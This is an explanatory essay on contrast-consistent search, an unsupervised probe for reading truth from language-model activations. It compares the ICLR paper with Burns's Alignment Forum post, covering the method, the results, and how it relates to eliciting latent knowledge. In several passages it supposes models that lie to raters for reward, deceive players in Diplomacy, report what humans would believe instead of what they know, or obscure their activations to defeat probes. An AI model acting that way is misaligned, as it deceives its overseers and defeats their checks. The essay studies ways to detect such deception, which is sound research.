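# How contrast-consistent search was presented to ICLR reviewers and to Alignment Forum readers

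## The method and the two texts that presented it

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for sorting statements into true and false by looking inside a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict text. It needs no examples that people have labeled true or false, and it does not use the model's written answers to questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICLR. About a week after the paper came out, its lead author, Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, published a companion piece on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its title was *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*.

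Both texts start from the same problem. A model trained to imitate human writing will also imitate human misconceptions. Developers can train it on human ratings instead, but that rewards whatever the raters find convincing, so when they can't check an answer, a false one that looks right is rewarded as much as a true one. Burns and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, not the model's abilities, so they don't expect larger models to fix it. In his post, Burns extends the concern to models with more knowledge than their raters. Such a model could make only claims that people can check, which would waste much of its knowledge, or it could go beyond them, in which case nobody would catch its errors.

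Alignment researchers had named this problem before either text appeared. In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot verify its answers. Suppose a model watches a vault through a camera, and a thief has taped a photograph of the untouched vault over the lens. The model may have worked out that the vault is empty. If it was trained on questions that people have answered, it could have learned to report either what it has worked out or what a person looking at the footage would believe. The two habits give identical answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training data do not favor the honest one, and they differ only in the cases where honesty would matter. EleutherAI, a research group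 known for its open models, observes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the usual way to find out what a model has encoded is to ask it in some form, which does not help if its answers are in doubt.

Burns does not claim in either text to have solved ELK as ARC posed it. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case. Burns and colleagues treat ELK as an empirical problem on which researchers can make some progress with current models, and they mention it only in the paper's related-work section, near the end. Burns mentions it near the start of the Forum post, in the section that sets out the problem.

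### How contrast-consistent search works

Exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true, and few other things a model might represent are likely to share this property. Burns and colleagues base their method on it. Without giving the method any correct answers, they search the model's internals for something that behaves like truth under negation, then check how well it matches the actual answers.

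Contrast-consistent search starts with a set of yes-no questions, each written out twice. "Are cats mammals?" becomes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, written $x^{+}$ and $x^{-}$. The endings can be any two mutually exclusive answers. For a film review they are "positive" and "negative". For a news story, the question offers the right topic and a randomly chosen wrong one, and the texts end in "choice 1" and "choice 2".

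The model then reads both texts and computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer of the network. CCS keeps only one list per text, from the last token and, by default, the last layer. In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text, including the proposed answer. Some models in the paper have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The researchers tried both halves of these models and kept whichever did better on the method's training objective. When they used the encoder, they had to give it the question and answer together, because the question alone would have produced the same activations for both texts in a pair.

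CCS does not change the model itself. It depends on the model's activations containing information about which answers are correct, which means that if the correct answers were available, a small classifier trained on these activations should be able to reproduce them with high accuracy.

**Normalization.** The two texts in a pair differ in whether they are true, but they also differ in their final word, and a search for consistency could easily settle on the word. A classifier that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would never contradict itself and would always be certain. It would also know nothing about cats. To block this, CCS computes the average of all the "Yes" activations and subtracts it from each of them, then does the same for the "No" activations with their own average:

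$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^{+}) = \phi(x_i^{+}) - \mu^{+}, \qquad \tilde{\phi}(x_i^{-}) = \phi(x_i^{-}) - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation vector for text $x$, and $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the two averages.

A simplified example shows why the method subtracts separate averages from the "Yes" and "No" texts. In this example, the activations have two coordinates. The first is 3 for texts ending in "Yes" and −3 for texts ending in "No", and the second is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Half the questions have the answer yes. Both coordinates average zero over the whole collection, so subtracting a single common average would change nothing. But the "Yes" texts average (3, 0) and the "No" texts average (−3, 0). Subtracting each group's own average makes the first coordinate zero everywhere and leaves the truth coordinate unchanged. Real activations are more complicated, and experiments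 are needed to determine whether the subtraction removes every effect of the final word.

Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but differently in the two versions of the paper. In the earlier version, they divide each coordinate by its standard deviation and note in a footnote that CCS only works if the mean is subtracted. In the later version, they drop the division from the main formula and describe a different rescaling, based on the average length of the vectors, in an appendix.

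**The probe.** A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. The one in CCS takes a weighted sum of the normalized activations, adds a constant, and passes the result through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function $\sigma$ that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}\tilde{\phi}(x) + b)$$

The output stands for the probability that text $x$ is true. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$. The weights define a direction in activation space, so people often describe CCS as a search for a "truth direction".

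**The loss.** With no correct answers to learn from, the probe needs some other measure of how badly it is doing. CCS uses the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the pairs. One penalty applies when the two probabilities in a pair fail to add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left(p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\right)^{2}$$

The other applies when neither of the two is close to 0:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^{+}),\, p(x^{-})\}^{2}$$

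For the question about cats, the probe might give 0.9 to the "Yes" text and 0.2 to the "No" text. A consistent probe that gave 0.2 to the "No" text would give 0.8 to the "Yes" text. This probe is off by 0.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The total loss for this pair is 0.05.

CCS turns the pair into one answer by averaging its two estimates of the probability that the answer is yes, $p(x^{+})$ and $1 - p(x^{-})$. In this example, the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85. An average above 0.5 counts as one answer and an average below 0.5 as the other. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of outputs.

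| p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The row of 0.5s shows why the loss includes a confidence term. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is useless, but its consistency loss is zero because its answers are perfectly consistent. The confidence loss raises its total to 0.25. (A constant 0.4 has a slightly lower total, 0.20, because its smaller minimum outweighs the added inconsistency, but it is no more informative.) The confidence loss is not enough by itself either, since a probe could bring it to zero by labeling every text false. Burns and colleagues interpret the two terms as two laws of logic: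 a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and one of them must be.

Training starts from random weights and runs for 1,000 passes over the data. The authors repeat it ten times from different starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, which again requires no correct answers. The repeats matter because probe quality can vary a good deal from run to run, as EleutherAI later reported. With a linear probe, all this takes little compute. In the paper's tests, the probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own prompted answers.

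The table's last row shows a gap in the method. Swapping the two probabilities leaves both losses unchanged but lowers the averaged prediction from 0.85 to 0.15. Because the formulas treat the two texts of a pair identically, a low loss shows that the probe has split the statements into two opposed groups, but not which group is true. Which group the probe labels as true depends on its random starting weights. To settle this in their evaluations, Burns and colleagues score both labelings against the test answers and report the better one.

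An appendix to the paper sketches a way to tell which group is the true one without being given any answers. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one group and "cats are birds" in the other. Exactly one of them is true, so "cats are mammals and cats are birds" is false, and "cats are mammals or cats are birds" is true. The probe's placement of these compound sentences then shows which group is which. This works only if the model can handle "and" and "or", and the paper presents it as something one could do in principle. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, uses logical conjunctions for this purpose.

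### Two venues and the order of events

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is one of the main annual conferences in machine learning, a field where researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. Its reviewers are researchers who mostly publish in the same area. They read a submission without the authors' names on it, score it, and exchange written comments with the authors on a public website. A senior reviewer then recommends a decision, which depends on whether the idea is new, the experiments are sound and the comparisons are fair. ICLR accepted the CCS paper as a poster, the standard form of acceptance. Burns and colleagues openly indicated the work's purpose in their keywords, which begin with AI alignment, honesty, truthfulness and AI safety.

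Approved members of the Alignment Forum publish when they like, without submission or refereeing, and readers respond with votes and comments. Posts there also appear on LessWrong, a larger discussion site with a wider readership, and the podcast edition of Burns's post carries the standard cross-post notice that it contains more technical jargon than usual. Many of the Forum's regular readers do alignment research themselves. They probably already knew the ELK report and cared more about whether an idea would still work on much stronger models than about a few points of accuracy on today's. Burns says at the start of the post that, unlike the paper, it addresses an alignment audience and is mainly conceptual.

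| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Submission to ICLR 2023 |
| 7 December 2022 | First version of the paper on arXiv, the public preprint server |
| Between 7 and 15 December 2022 | Burns's summary thread on Twitter |
| Between 12 and 15 December 2022 | The post on the Alignment Forum |
| January 2023 | ICLR accepts the paper as a poster |
| 2 March 2024 | Second version of the paper on arXiv |

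Two of these dates are ranges because they are inferred from links on other pages. A digest of forum posts from the week of 12 to 18 December lists the post, and a LessWrong comment from the evening of 15 December links to it. The post's opening paragraph refers to the Twitter thread, so the thread cannot be later than the post.

ICLR's reviews came in during November 2022, and the acknowledgements in the December preprint already include thanks to anonymous reviewers. The reviewers therefore judged the paper before the post existed, which matters for any comparison of how the two audiences reacted. Forum readers could read the paper and the post together, along with the thread, a third and much shorter account.

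Burns and his co-authors revised the preprint fifteen months after the post. Besides changing the normalization, they made some of the wording more careful. The introduction to the first version says that their work "suggests" that an outside source of correct answers may be unnecessary, while the revised introduction says that it "serves as a proof of concept" for the same idea. The caption to the opening figure originally described the method as purely unsupervised and relying only on the consistency of truth. The revised caption says that the method uses no labels and no model outputs, which is narrower and easier to defend. They left the list of limitations unchanged and did not add Burns's warning to Forum readers that a probe of this kind might find what a human would say is true instead of what the model believes.

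## What the conference paper claimed and measured

Burns and colleagues start from the idea that a model can represent truth internally even when its training leads it to write falsehoods. Training can produce internal representations related to truth because many tasks depend on whether a text is accurate.

CCS also relies on truth being one of only a few features in the model that reverse when a statement is negated. The authors don't prove this or count how many other features would pass the same test. Their evidence is therefore mostly a set of accuracy figures, and its strength depends heavily on what they compare those figures with.

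### Six models and ten datasets

The researchers tested six models of three designs. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which process a whole text at once and are trained to fill in blanked-out words. GPT-J, which has six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), is a decoder. It processes text from left to right and predicts the next word, as GPT-3 and later chatbots do. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 combine an encoder with a decoder.

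The ten datasets cover six kinds of task, each of which the researchers recast as a choice between two answers:

| Task | Datasets | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDB, Amazon | Whether a review is positive or negative |
| Topic | AG-News, DBpedia-14 | Which of two topics fits a text |
| Inference | RTE, QNLI | Whether a passage implies a statement, or contains the answer to a question |
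| Story completion | COPA, Story-Cloze | Which cause, effect or ending is more plausible |
| Question answering | BoolQ | Whether the answer to a question is yes or no |
| Physical common sense | PIQA | Which of two solutions to a practical problem works |

They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from COPA, which has no more), split evenly between the two answers. They trained the probe on 60% of the examples, without the answers, and tested it on the other 40%. Each dataset came with between 8 and 13 differently worded prompts for the same task, about nine on average, though the appendix lists only five for QNLI.

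They compared four main methods. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets the question without any solved examples, and its answer is whichever label it considers more probable. Models often favor one label regardless of the question, so the researchers also tested a calibrated version. If $l_{+}$ and $l_{-}$ are the model's raw scores for the two labels, calibrated zero-shot picks the positive label only when

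$$l_{+} > l_{-} + \gamma$$

and the researchers set the threshold $\gamma$ so that each label wins half the time. Suppose a model calls 80 out of 100 reviews positive when only 50 are. Raising $\gamma$ turns the 30 least convincing positives into negatives. This correction suits these tests particularly well, because the researchers had balanced the answers beforehand.

The other two methods are CCS and logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier to labeled examples. Logistic regression uses the same activations as CCS but is trained with the correct answers, so the paper treats its accuracy as a ceiling.

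RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which don't readily answer prompts, so the researchers first trained both on MNLI, a labeled dataset about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They used the difference between the probabilities of implication and contradiction as the model's answer, and ran CCS on the same retrained models to keep the comparison fair. UnifiedQA and T0 had also been trained on human-labeled examples before the experiment. So although CCS itself uses no labels, at least four of the six models had already been trained on many labeled examples.

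### Where the four points come from

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, averaged over all datasets and prompts. The last column is the difference between CCS and calibrated zero-shot.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | +2.2 |
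| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | +5.7 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | +1.7 |
| **Mean of these five** | **62.8** | **67.2** | **71.2** | **83.7** | **+4.0** |
| T0 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | −12.9 |

The 4% in the abstract is the difference, in percentage points, between 71.2 for CCS and 67.2 for calibrated zero-shot prompting. Burns and colleagues could have reported a gap of 8.4 points by comparing CCS with ordinary zero-shot prompting, but they chose the harder comparison. Unless they note otherwise, "zero-shot" in the paper means the calibrated version.

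In the abstract they also attribute the 4% to "6 models", but the average covers five. They left out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. T0's prompted answers are therefore not really zero-shot, and excluding them from the comparison seems fair to me. With T0 in the average, the gain would shrink to 1.2 points. T0's results still show how much CCS can miss. Logistic regression reaches 90.5% on T0's activations, so a linear probe can read the answers from them, but CCS reaches only 77.6%. Training one CCS probe on all the datasets together raises that to 84.8%, but adds just 0.3 points to the average of the other five models.

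The gain is also very uneven. T5 alone accounts for more than three-fifths of it, and the average gain across the other four models is just under 2 points. T5's own answers were poor, at 58.8% even after calibration, where guessing would give 50%. Its activations contained much more information, since logistic regression on them reached 84.6%. This fits the authors' view that a model can represent answers it doesn't give, but it could also mean that zero-shot prompting is a bad way to get answers from T5. On UnifiedQA, which answers prompts well, CCS reaches its highest accuracy in the table but adds only 1.7 points. On GPT-J, the only one of the six built like a modern chatbot, CCS beats the model's own answers by 5.7 points but is still right only 61.7% of the time.

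Measured against the ceiling, CCS closes about a quarter of the distance between calibrated zero-shot and logistic regression (4.0 of 16.5 points).

An appendix deals with statistical significance. With nine prompts, ten datasets and five models, the averages rest on about 180,000 scored answers, but these come from only 3,800 different test questions. The authors use the smaller number to get a cautious upper bound on the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance in drawing the questions:

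$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{3800}} \approx 0.008$$

The standard error is 0.8 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points is about five standard errors, and "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports significance at the 0.00001 level. The calculation accounts only for chance variation in which questions were sampled. It doesn't show whether five other models would have had the same average gain, and the spread from −2.2 to +12.7 suggests that the choice of models matters a good deal more than the choice of questions.

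### Different wordings and misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by computing the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts for each model and dataset, then averaging the results. The average was 6.1 points for calibrated zero-shot and 3.2 for CCS, the basis for their claim that CCS cuts prompt sensitivity in half. For UnifiedQA it fell from 7.1 to 2.7. Lower sensitivity would be useful where nobody has the correct answers needed to test which wording works best. However, the comparison is slightly uneven because a CCS probe trains by default on all of a dataset's prompts together, while in zero-shot prompting the model handles each one separately. This pooling may account for some of the reduction in sensitivity.

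The misleading-prompt experiment is closer to the paper's purpose of recovering the right answer when the model's output is wrong. The researchers put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt. According to these answers, Americans live for 10 years, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955, and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context might then answer the real question wrongly, even if it represents the correct answer internally.

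| Model | Calibrated zero-shot, normal → misleading | CCS, normal → misleading |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |

On UnifiedQA, as Burns and his co-authors hoped, zero-shot accuracy dropped by 9.5 points and CCS accuracy rose slightly. But the prefix of absurd answers clearly misled only UnifiedQA, and GPT-J's answers even improved. On DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points and zero-shot prompting lost less than one. Burns and his co-authors acknowledge in the main text that most of the models withstood the prefix, but in the abstract they make only the general claim that CCS keeps its accuracy when researchers prompt models to answer incorrectly. *My Reservations About Discovering Latent Knowledge*,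 a LessWrong critique of the paper, objects that a test which fails to mislead five of six models can't establish much about robustness.

Even the UnifiedQA result is hard to interpret. The authors report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar kind of prompt may have caused the effect, rather than imitation of false answers. They also listed the 100 words to which UnifiedQA gave the highest probability on the film reviews. Without the prefix, "positive" and "negative" came first. With it, many of the top words were numbers or otherwise irrelevant, apparently because several of the absurd answers were numbers. The authors see this as some evidence of imitation. It does look like imitation of the prefix's format, but a model that favors numbers when asked about a film review seems confused, which is different from giving a false answer while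 representing the true one.

The result also depends on which part of the model the researchers probed. The main experiment used UnifiedQA's encoder. When they used the decoder, which produces the model's answers, the misleading prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for zero-shot prompting.

### Tests of what the probe had found

A probe can score well on a dataset by picking up a quirk of that dataset, such as which label is more often correct, rather than by finding truth. To check for this, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on every other one, including pairs with entirely different answer words. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, 0.6 points better than probes trained and tested on the same data. The authors speculate that easy tasks such as sentiment produce an especially clear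 difference between right and wrong answers. Probes trained on film reviews and on encyclopedia topics also did about equally well, which suggests they had found similar directions.

These results are good evidence that the probes don't just rely on a quirk of a single dataset. They are weaker evidence for a single representation of truth, partly because of how the researchers ran the test. They normalized the activations separately for each dataset, so a probe needs a batch of unlabeled examples from the new task before it can transfer. They also say that in their evaluations generally, they took the better of the two labelings on each test set. If they scored transfer this way too, putting true statements in one group for reviews and in the opposite group for news topics would not lower a probe's score. The researchers head the section with the unqualified claim that CCS finds a task-agnostic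 representation of truth, but in the text they conclude only that models "may" have one and that CCS "may" approximately find it.

Another possibility is that CCS merely recovers the answers the model was about to give. If so, it should work best in the last layers. The researchers applied CCS at every second layer and found that it worked better in the middle layers than in the last ones for T5 and UnifiedQA. They read this, together with the decoder result above, as a sign that intermediate layers are less tied to the model's output and that CCS can take advantage of this.

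The researchers also tested a case where the model's output should be nearly useless. DeBERTa is trained to fill in blanked-out words, so if a text contains no blanks, its most likely output at each position is the word already there. They gave a DeBERTa model without the extra MNLI training Amazon reviews with no blanks, and put the proposed label near the beginning of the text, far from the last token that CCS uses. CCS reached 93.7%, while an adapted form of calibrated zero-shot, which compared the output scores for "positive" and "negative" at the last token, reached 71.6%.

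This is probably the paper's clearest evidence that CCS does more than repeat the model's output. Because the model had no MNLI training, the result also partly addresses the worry about labels in earlier training. But it covers only one model, one dataset and one custom prompt, and sentiment is an easy task for this model. CCS also gets about 94% on Amazon with the retrained DeBERTa, compared with an average of 78.5% over all ten datasets.

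Finally, the authors argue that truth is a "salient" feature, meaning one that is easy to find. CCS often did well with few contrast pairs and sometimes with only one, although results then varied a lot between datasets. This small-data test relied indirectly on labels, because the researchers trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, and finding that prompt requires the correct answers. Two simpler clustering methods also came within about a point of CCS's average accuracy.

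### Zero-shot prompting as the rival

The paper's headline result is its comparison with zero-shot prompting, but Burns and colleagues write that beating this baseline wasn't their main goal. They chose it because prompting was the usual way to get at what a model knows, and because it represents what the model says. If a probe trained without labels can match the model's answers without using them, then it is at least possible to classify statements from activations alone.

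For that purpose, matching the prompting baseline would have been nearly as good as beating it. A conference reviewer can easily recognize a gain of 4 points, but it doesn't measure whether the probe stays right when the output goes wrong, which is what the authors most wanted to know. Only the misleading prefix and the DeBERTa test address that directly. The baseline is also a fairly plain form of prompting. None of the four main methods gives the model solved examples or asks it to reason before it answers. The LessWrong critique *My Reservations About Discovering Latent Knowledge* suggests that simply telling a model that it gives correct answers might have raised the 67% baseline, and proposes trying the same instruction with CCS.

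### "Knowledge" and "truth"

In the introduction, Burns and colleagues put "beliefs" and "knowledge" in quotation marks. Elsewhere they mostly drop the quotation marks, and one section is titled "Truth is a salient feature". They never define what it would take for a model to know something, but in practice they count a model as having the relevant knowledge if a small probe could learn the right answers from its activations. They measure success by agreement with the dataset's answers.

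The word "truth" fits some of those answers better than others. BoolQ consists of ordinary yes-no questions. For a film review, a "true" text ends in the label that matches the reviewer's opinion, and for Story-Cloze it ends in the more plausible choice. The authors chose this breadth deliberately because they want truthfulness to include reasoning and inference as well as facts.

People could supply all the answers in these datasets. A probe that tracked what an informed person would say could therefore score as well as one that tracked the truth, and the accuracy table can't distinguish the two. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" comes close to making this point when it introduces its analysis. It says that CCS "just finds a direction in representation space that attains high accuracy," and asks in what sense the direction represents truth. It then tests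 whether the direction reflects quirks of a dataset or copies the model's output, but doesn't test whether it tracks human opinion.

### What the authors concede

The discussion of limitations is short. The activations contain the right answers only if the model can judge whether the input is true and does so while reading it. The authors write that it isn't clear when these conditions hold. For example, a model might be able to work out that a statement is false but not do so because its task doesn't require it.

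They also concede that they did not test CCS on models that lie or deceive, because they knew of no suitable test, and they propose lie detection as a good trial for the method. They add that the method might first need changes to make sure it recovers the truth of an input "rather than what the model says". This distinguishes truth from the model's output, but their list of limitations does not include the distinction between truth and what a person would believe, which is central to ELK.

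The other items on the list are improvements: more consistency constraints, better reliability, calibrated probabilities, support for questions with more than two answers or no clear-cut answer, and a smaller gap to logistic regression. The paper covers the sign choice, which is deciding which of the probe's two groups is the true one, in the method section and an appendix but does not list it among the limitations.

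### Alignment in a machine learning paper

The paper is about alignment as well as machine learning. Burns wrote in his Forum post that the post, unlike the paper, was for an alignment audience, which describes his readers fairly but could suggest that the paper is only about machine learning.

Burns and colleagues listed alignment and safety before large language models and interpretability in the paper's keywords. The conference listing also has the broad label "Social Aspects of Machine Learning". They begin the abstract by observing that training can be "misaligned with the truth".

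Burns and colleagues connect CCS to alignment more directly toward the end of the paper. In the related-work section, they imagine agents trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players profit from lying to each other. Such agents might lie in ways that are hard to detect but still represent internally that they are lying, and a method like CCS might catch them. In the conclusion, they consider a model that lies about its bad behavior because human evaluators would otherwise give it a lower reward. A method that doesn't need evaluators might still work on such a model.

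The paper cites the ELK report once, after a group of proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. The comparison takes three sentences, and a reader unfamiliar with the report would learn nothing from them about the danger of a model that reports what people would believe. The acknowledgements show a closer connection, with thanks to Paul Christiano, one of the report's three authors, for discussions about the longer-term impact of the work.

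The evidence is ordinary machine learning, with standard datasets, a baseline, a ceiling and significance tests. None of the experiments involves a model that lies for a reward, or uses questions that people can't answer. Burns and his co-authors use the alignment problem to motivate a method without labels, and use the experiments to argue that unsupervised methods are "both a tractable and underexplored research direction". Burns continued in that direction as a co-author of *Unsupervised Elicitation*, in which Wen, Ankner and colleagues report an algorithm that is competitive with training on human labels in tests of common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness.

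## What the Alignment Forum post added

The ten datasets in the paper contain only questions that people can answer. In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns asks whether a method like CCS could find the right answers inside a model when the people checking it can't answer the questions themselves. He reports no new experiments. Most of his argument is prediction about future models, and he warns that it is a rough sketch, that he often changes his mind, and that he is more confident in the general intuitions than in the details.

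Burns calls the future model GPT-n, a much more capable successor to GPT-3. Suppose developers train GPT-n to predict news articles from their publication dates, and it learns to predict next year's articles well. Somewhere in its network, it must then have a better picture of the world than people do. Its output would still imitate journalists, including their mistakes. Burns writes that nobody knows, even in principle, how to recover the "beliefs" or "knowledge" of such a model.

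Collin Burns thinks that making models robustly honest would solve much of the alignment problem. In an interview with the podcast *The Inside View* after the paper came out, he said that every scenario that frightens him involves AI systems deceiving people. If a model were always honest, people could ask it whether it was about to do something dangerous, and it would tell them. He prefers "honest" to "truthful" because he wants to find out what the model itself believes, without having to specify what is true.

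### Evidence about models that don't exist yet

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. Human feedback works reasonably well on GPT-3, which Burns considers at most human-level, because people can judge its answers. In the interview, he said that it would stop giving a useful signal once the raters couldn't evaluate what the model was doing. Success with human feedback on GPT-3 is therefore little evidence that it will work on GPT-n, whose answers people won't be able to judge.

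He had a similar complaint about alignment research in general. He thought much of the theoretical work was hard to verify and too concerned with the worst case, when deep learning systems often generalize better than anyone can explain. Experiments give researchers feedback, but it's easy to run experiments that apply only to current systems. He wanted today's test problems to be as similar as possible to the problem of aligning future systems, and leaving out human feedback was one way to do that. He thought debate and amplification, two proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, had a reasonable chance of working. But he also thought too many researchers were leaning toward such approaches before the field had worked out which approach was right.

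Burns argues for unsupervised methods because they can treat questions the same way whether or not people know the answers. Given 1,000 questions that people can answer and 1,000 that they can't, someone training a probe on correct labels can use only the first 1,000 and must hope that the result carries over to the rest. CCS can use all 2,000, because it needs only the two versions of each question. Burns concludes that if an unsupervised method works on human-level questions, this may be meaningful evidence that it will work on superhuman ones.

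Burns himself points out a gap in this argument. Even if CCS runs the same way on both kinds of question, the model may process them differently. CCS looks for truth-like features, which are properties of the activations that behave like truth under negation. Burns guesses that current models have only one kind, and that it corresponds very roughly to "what a human would say is true". A superhuman model might also represent its own beliefs. If he is right about current models, the probes in the paper found human opinion, because the models had no separate beliefs to find. The experiments would then show that CCS can find a truth-like feature when a model has only one kind, but not which kind it would find when a model has two.

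He also uses "unsupervised" in a strict sense. CCS avoids the model's outputs as well as labels, because those outputs are predictions of what people would write, and people are unreliable. GPT-3's written answers are unsupervised in a weaker sense, since nobody labeled its training text for truth.

Burns makes the problem easier than ARC's version of ELK in two ways. First, he takes what he calls a "non-worst-case" view, which allows a solution to rely on structure that neural networks happen to have, even if no theory guarantees it. He suspects that a solution may need to rely on such structure. Second, he assumes that GPT-n doesn't actively try to obscure its representations. This is a large assumption, because a model that scrambled its activations could defeat a probe trained with labels as easily as one trained without them.

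In the interview he was fairly hopeful even about models that lie. He expected a lying system to have features that correlate with lying, perhaps something like a neuron for "Am I in deceptive mode?", or else a more complicated pattern that a medium-sized neural network could pick up. (A LessWrong reader objected that an AI system might deceive people by first deceiving itself, as humans do.)

### Why the search might succeed

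Burns writes that before the paper, it wasn't clear to him that anyone could classify statements as true or false from unlabeled activations even slightly better than chance. He believes that alignment researchers had ignored unsupervised methods because the task seemed impossible, and he counts correcting that impression among the paper's main contributions. In the comments, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, called this claim an overstatement.

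Burns's first reason for expecting success is that keeping track of truth could help a language model predict text. Networks learn features that help with their task. For example, image models learn to detect edges, and language models learn to track whether a text is positive or negative. If a text has been accurate so far, it will probably stay accurate, so a model that keeps track of accuracy can predict the next words better.

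He also expects such features to take a simple form, citing the view of Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, that features correspond to directions in activation space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, in which each word is a list of numbers. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". In computer vision, linear classifiers can sort images into categories well using the activations of networks trained without category labels. If a language model also represents truth as a direction, a linear probe could read it. Burns thinks alignment researchers underrate this evidence, and he would bet that the pattern will more or less hold in the first superhuman language models.

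Burns's remaining reason is that truth reverses under negation and few other features do, a property built into the CCS loss. Together these reasons make it plausible that a model represents something like truth and that a probe can find it, but they don't favor truth over human opinion. What people believe is also mostly consistent under negation, and it may be more useful for a model that learns by predicting human text to represent that. He accepts that a future model may have several truth-like features but expects there to be few.

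### What the results support

Burns separates these predictions from the paper's findings. He predicts that future models will represent truth in a simple way on questions that people can't answer, but writes that the results don't show whether they will. The results also don't show that existing models have beliefs "in a very meaningful sense". He suspects that future models will have beliefs in a stronger sense than current ones, but he can't say what that sense is and doubts that his plan depends on it. In a footnote, he adds that his interest in the question is pragmatic and asks whether it would basically be fine for people to act as though the model's outputs were true.

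The researchers also haven't shown that they can tell a model's belief from what a human would say, in current or future models. They haven't recovered any superhuman knowledge. They also haven't caught a deceptive model lying, so they can't make claims about cases like the paper's hypothetical Diplomacy agents. Burns attributes the last two gaps to a lack of good tests. He says he was already thinking about how to test for superhuman knowledge, and that detecting deception might require changes to CCS.

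Burns also doesn't consider CCS a finished method. He writes that it occasionally does no better than chance and that it seemed to work less consistently on autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time from left to right. He and his co-authors didn't understand why and hadn't tried hard to fix it. Their published accuracy table only partly supports the claim about autoregressive models. CCS falls 16.4 points short of logistic regression on GPT-J, the only purely autoregressive model of the six, but it falls 17.7 points short on RoBERTa, an encoder. Burns may have had other experiments in mind. The weakness would matter for his plan because GPT-n would be autoregressive.

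He credits the paper with showing that a probe can classify question-and-answer texts as true or false with surprisingly high accuracy and no human supervision, which he loosely compares to "unsupervised mind reading". He had doubted that anyone could beat chance, so chance is the natural baseline for this claim. Chance is slightly above 50% here because the researchers score both labelings and keep the better one. With 400 independent test questions, random guessing would average about 52%. CCS averages 71.2%, well above this baseline, though its lead over zero-shot prompting is 4 points.

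Burns also counts it as a result that CCS works in some cases where the model's outputs are unreliable, such as when the model is prompted to write false text. He is less careful here than in the paper, which reports that most of the models withstood the misleading prefix and that a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. He leaves out both points, though he asks for better tests in which models lie more explicitly. The DeBERTa experiment, in which CCS was much more accurate than the model's own output, supports his claim better.

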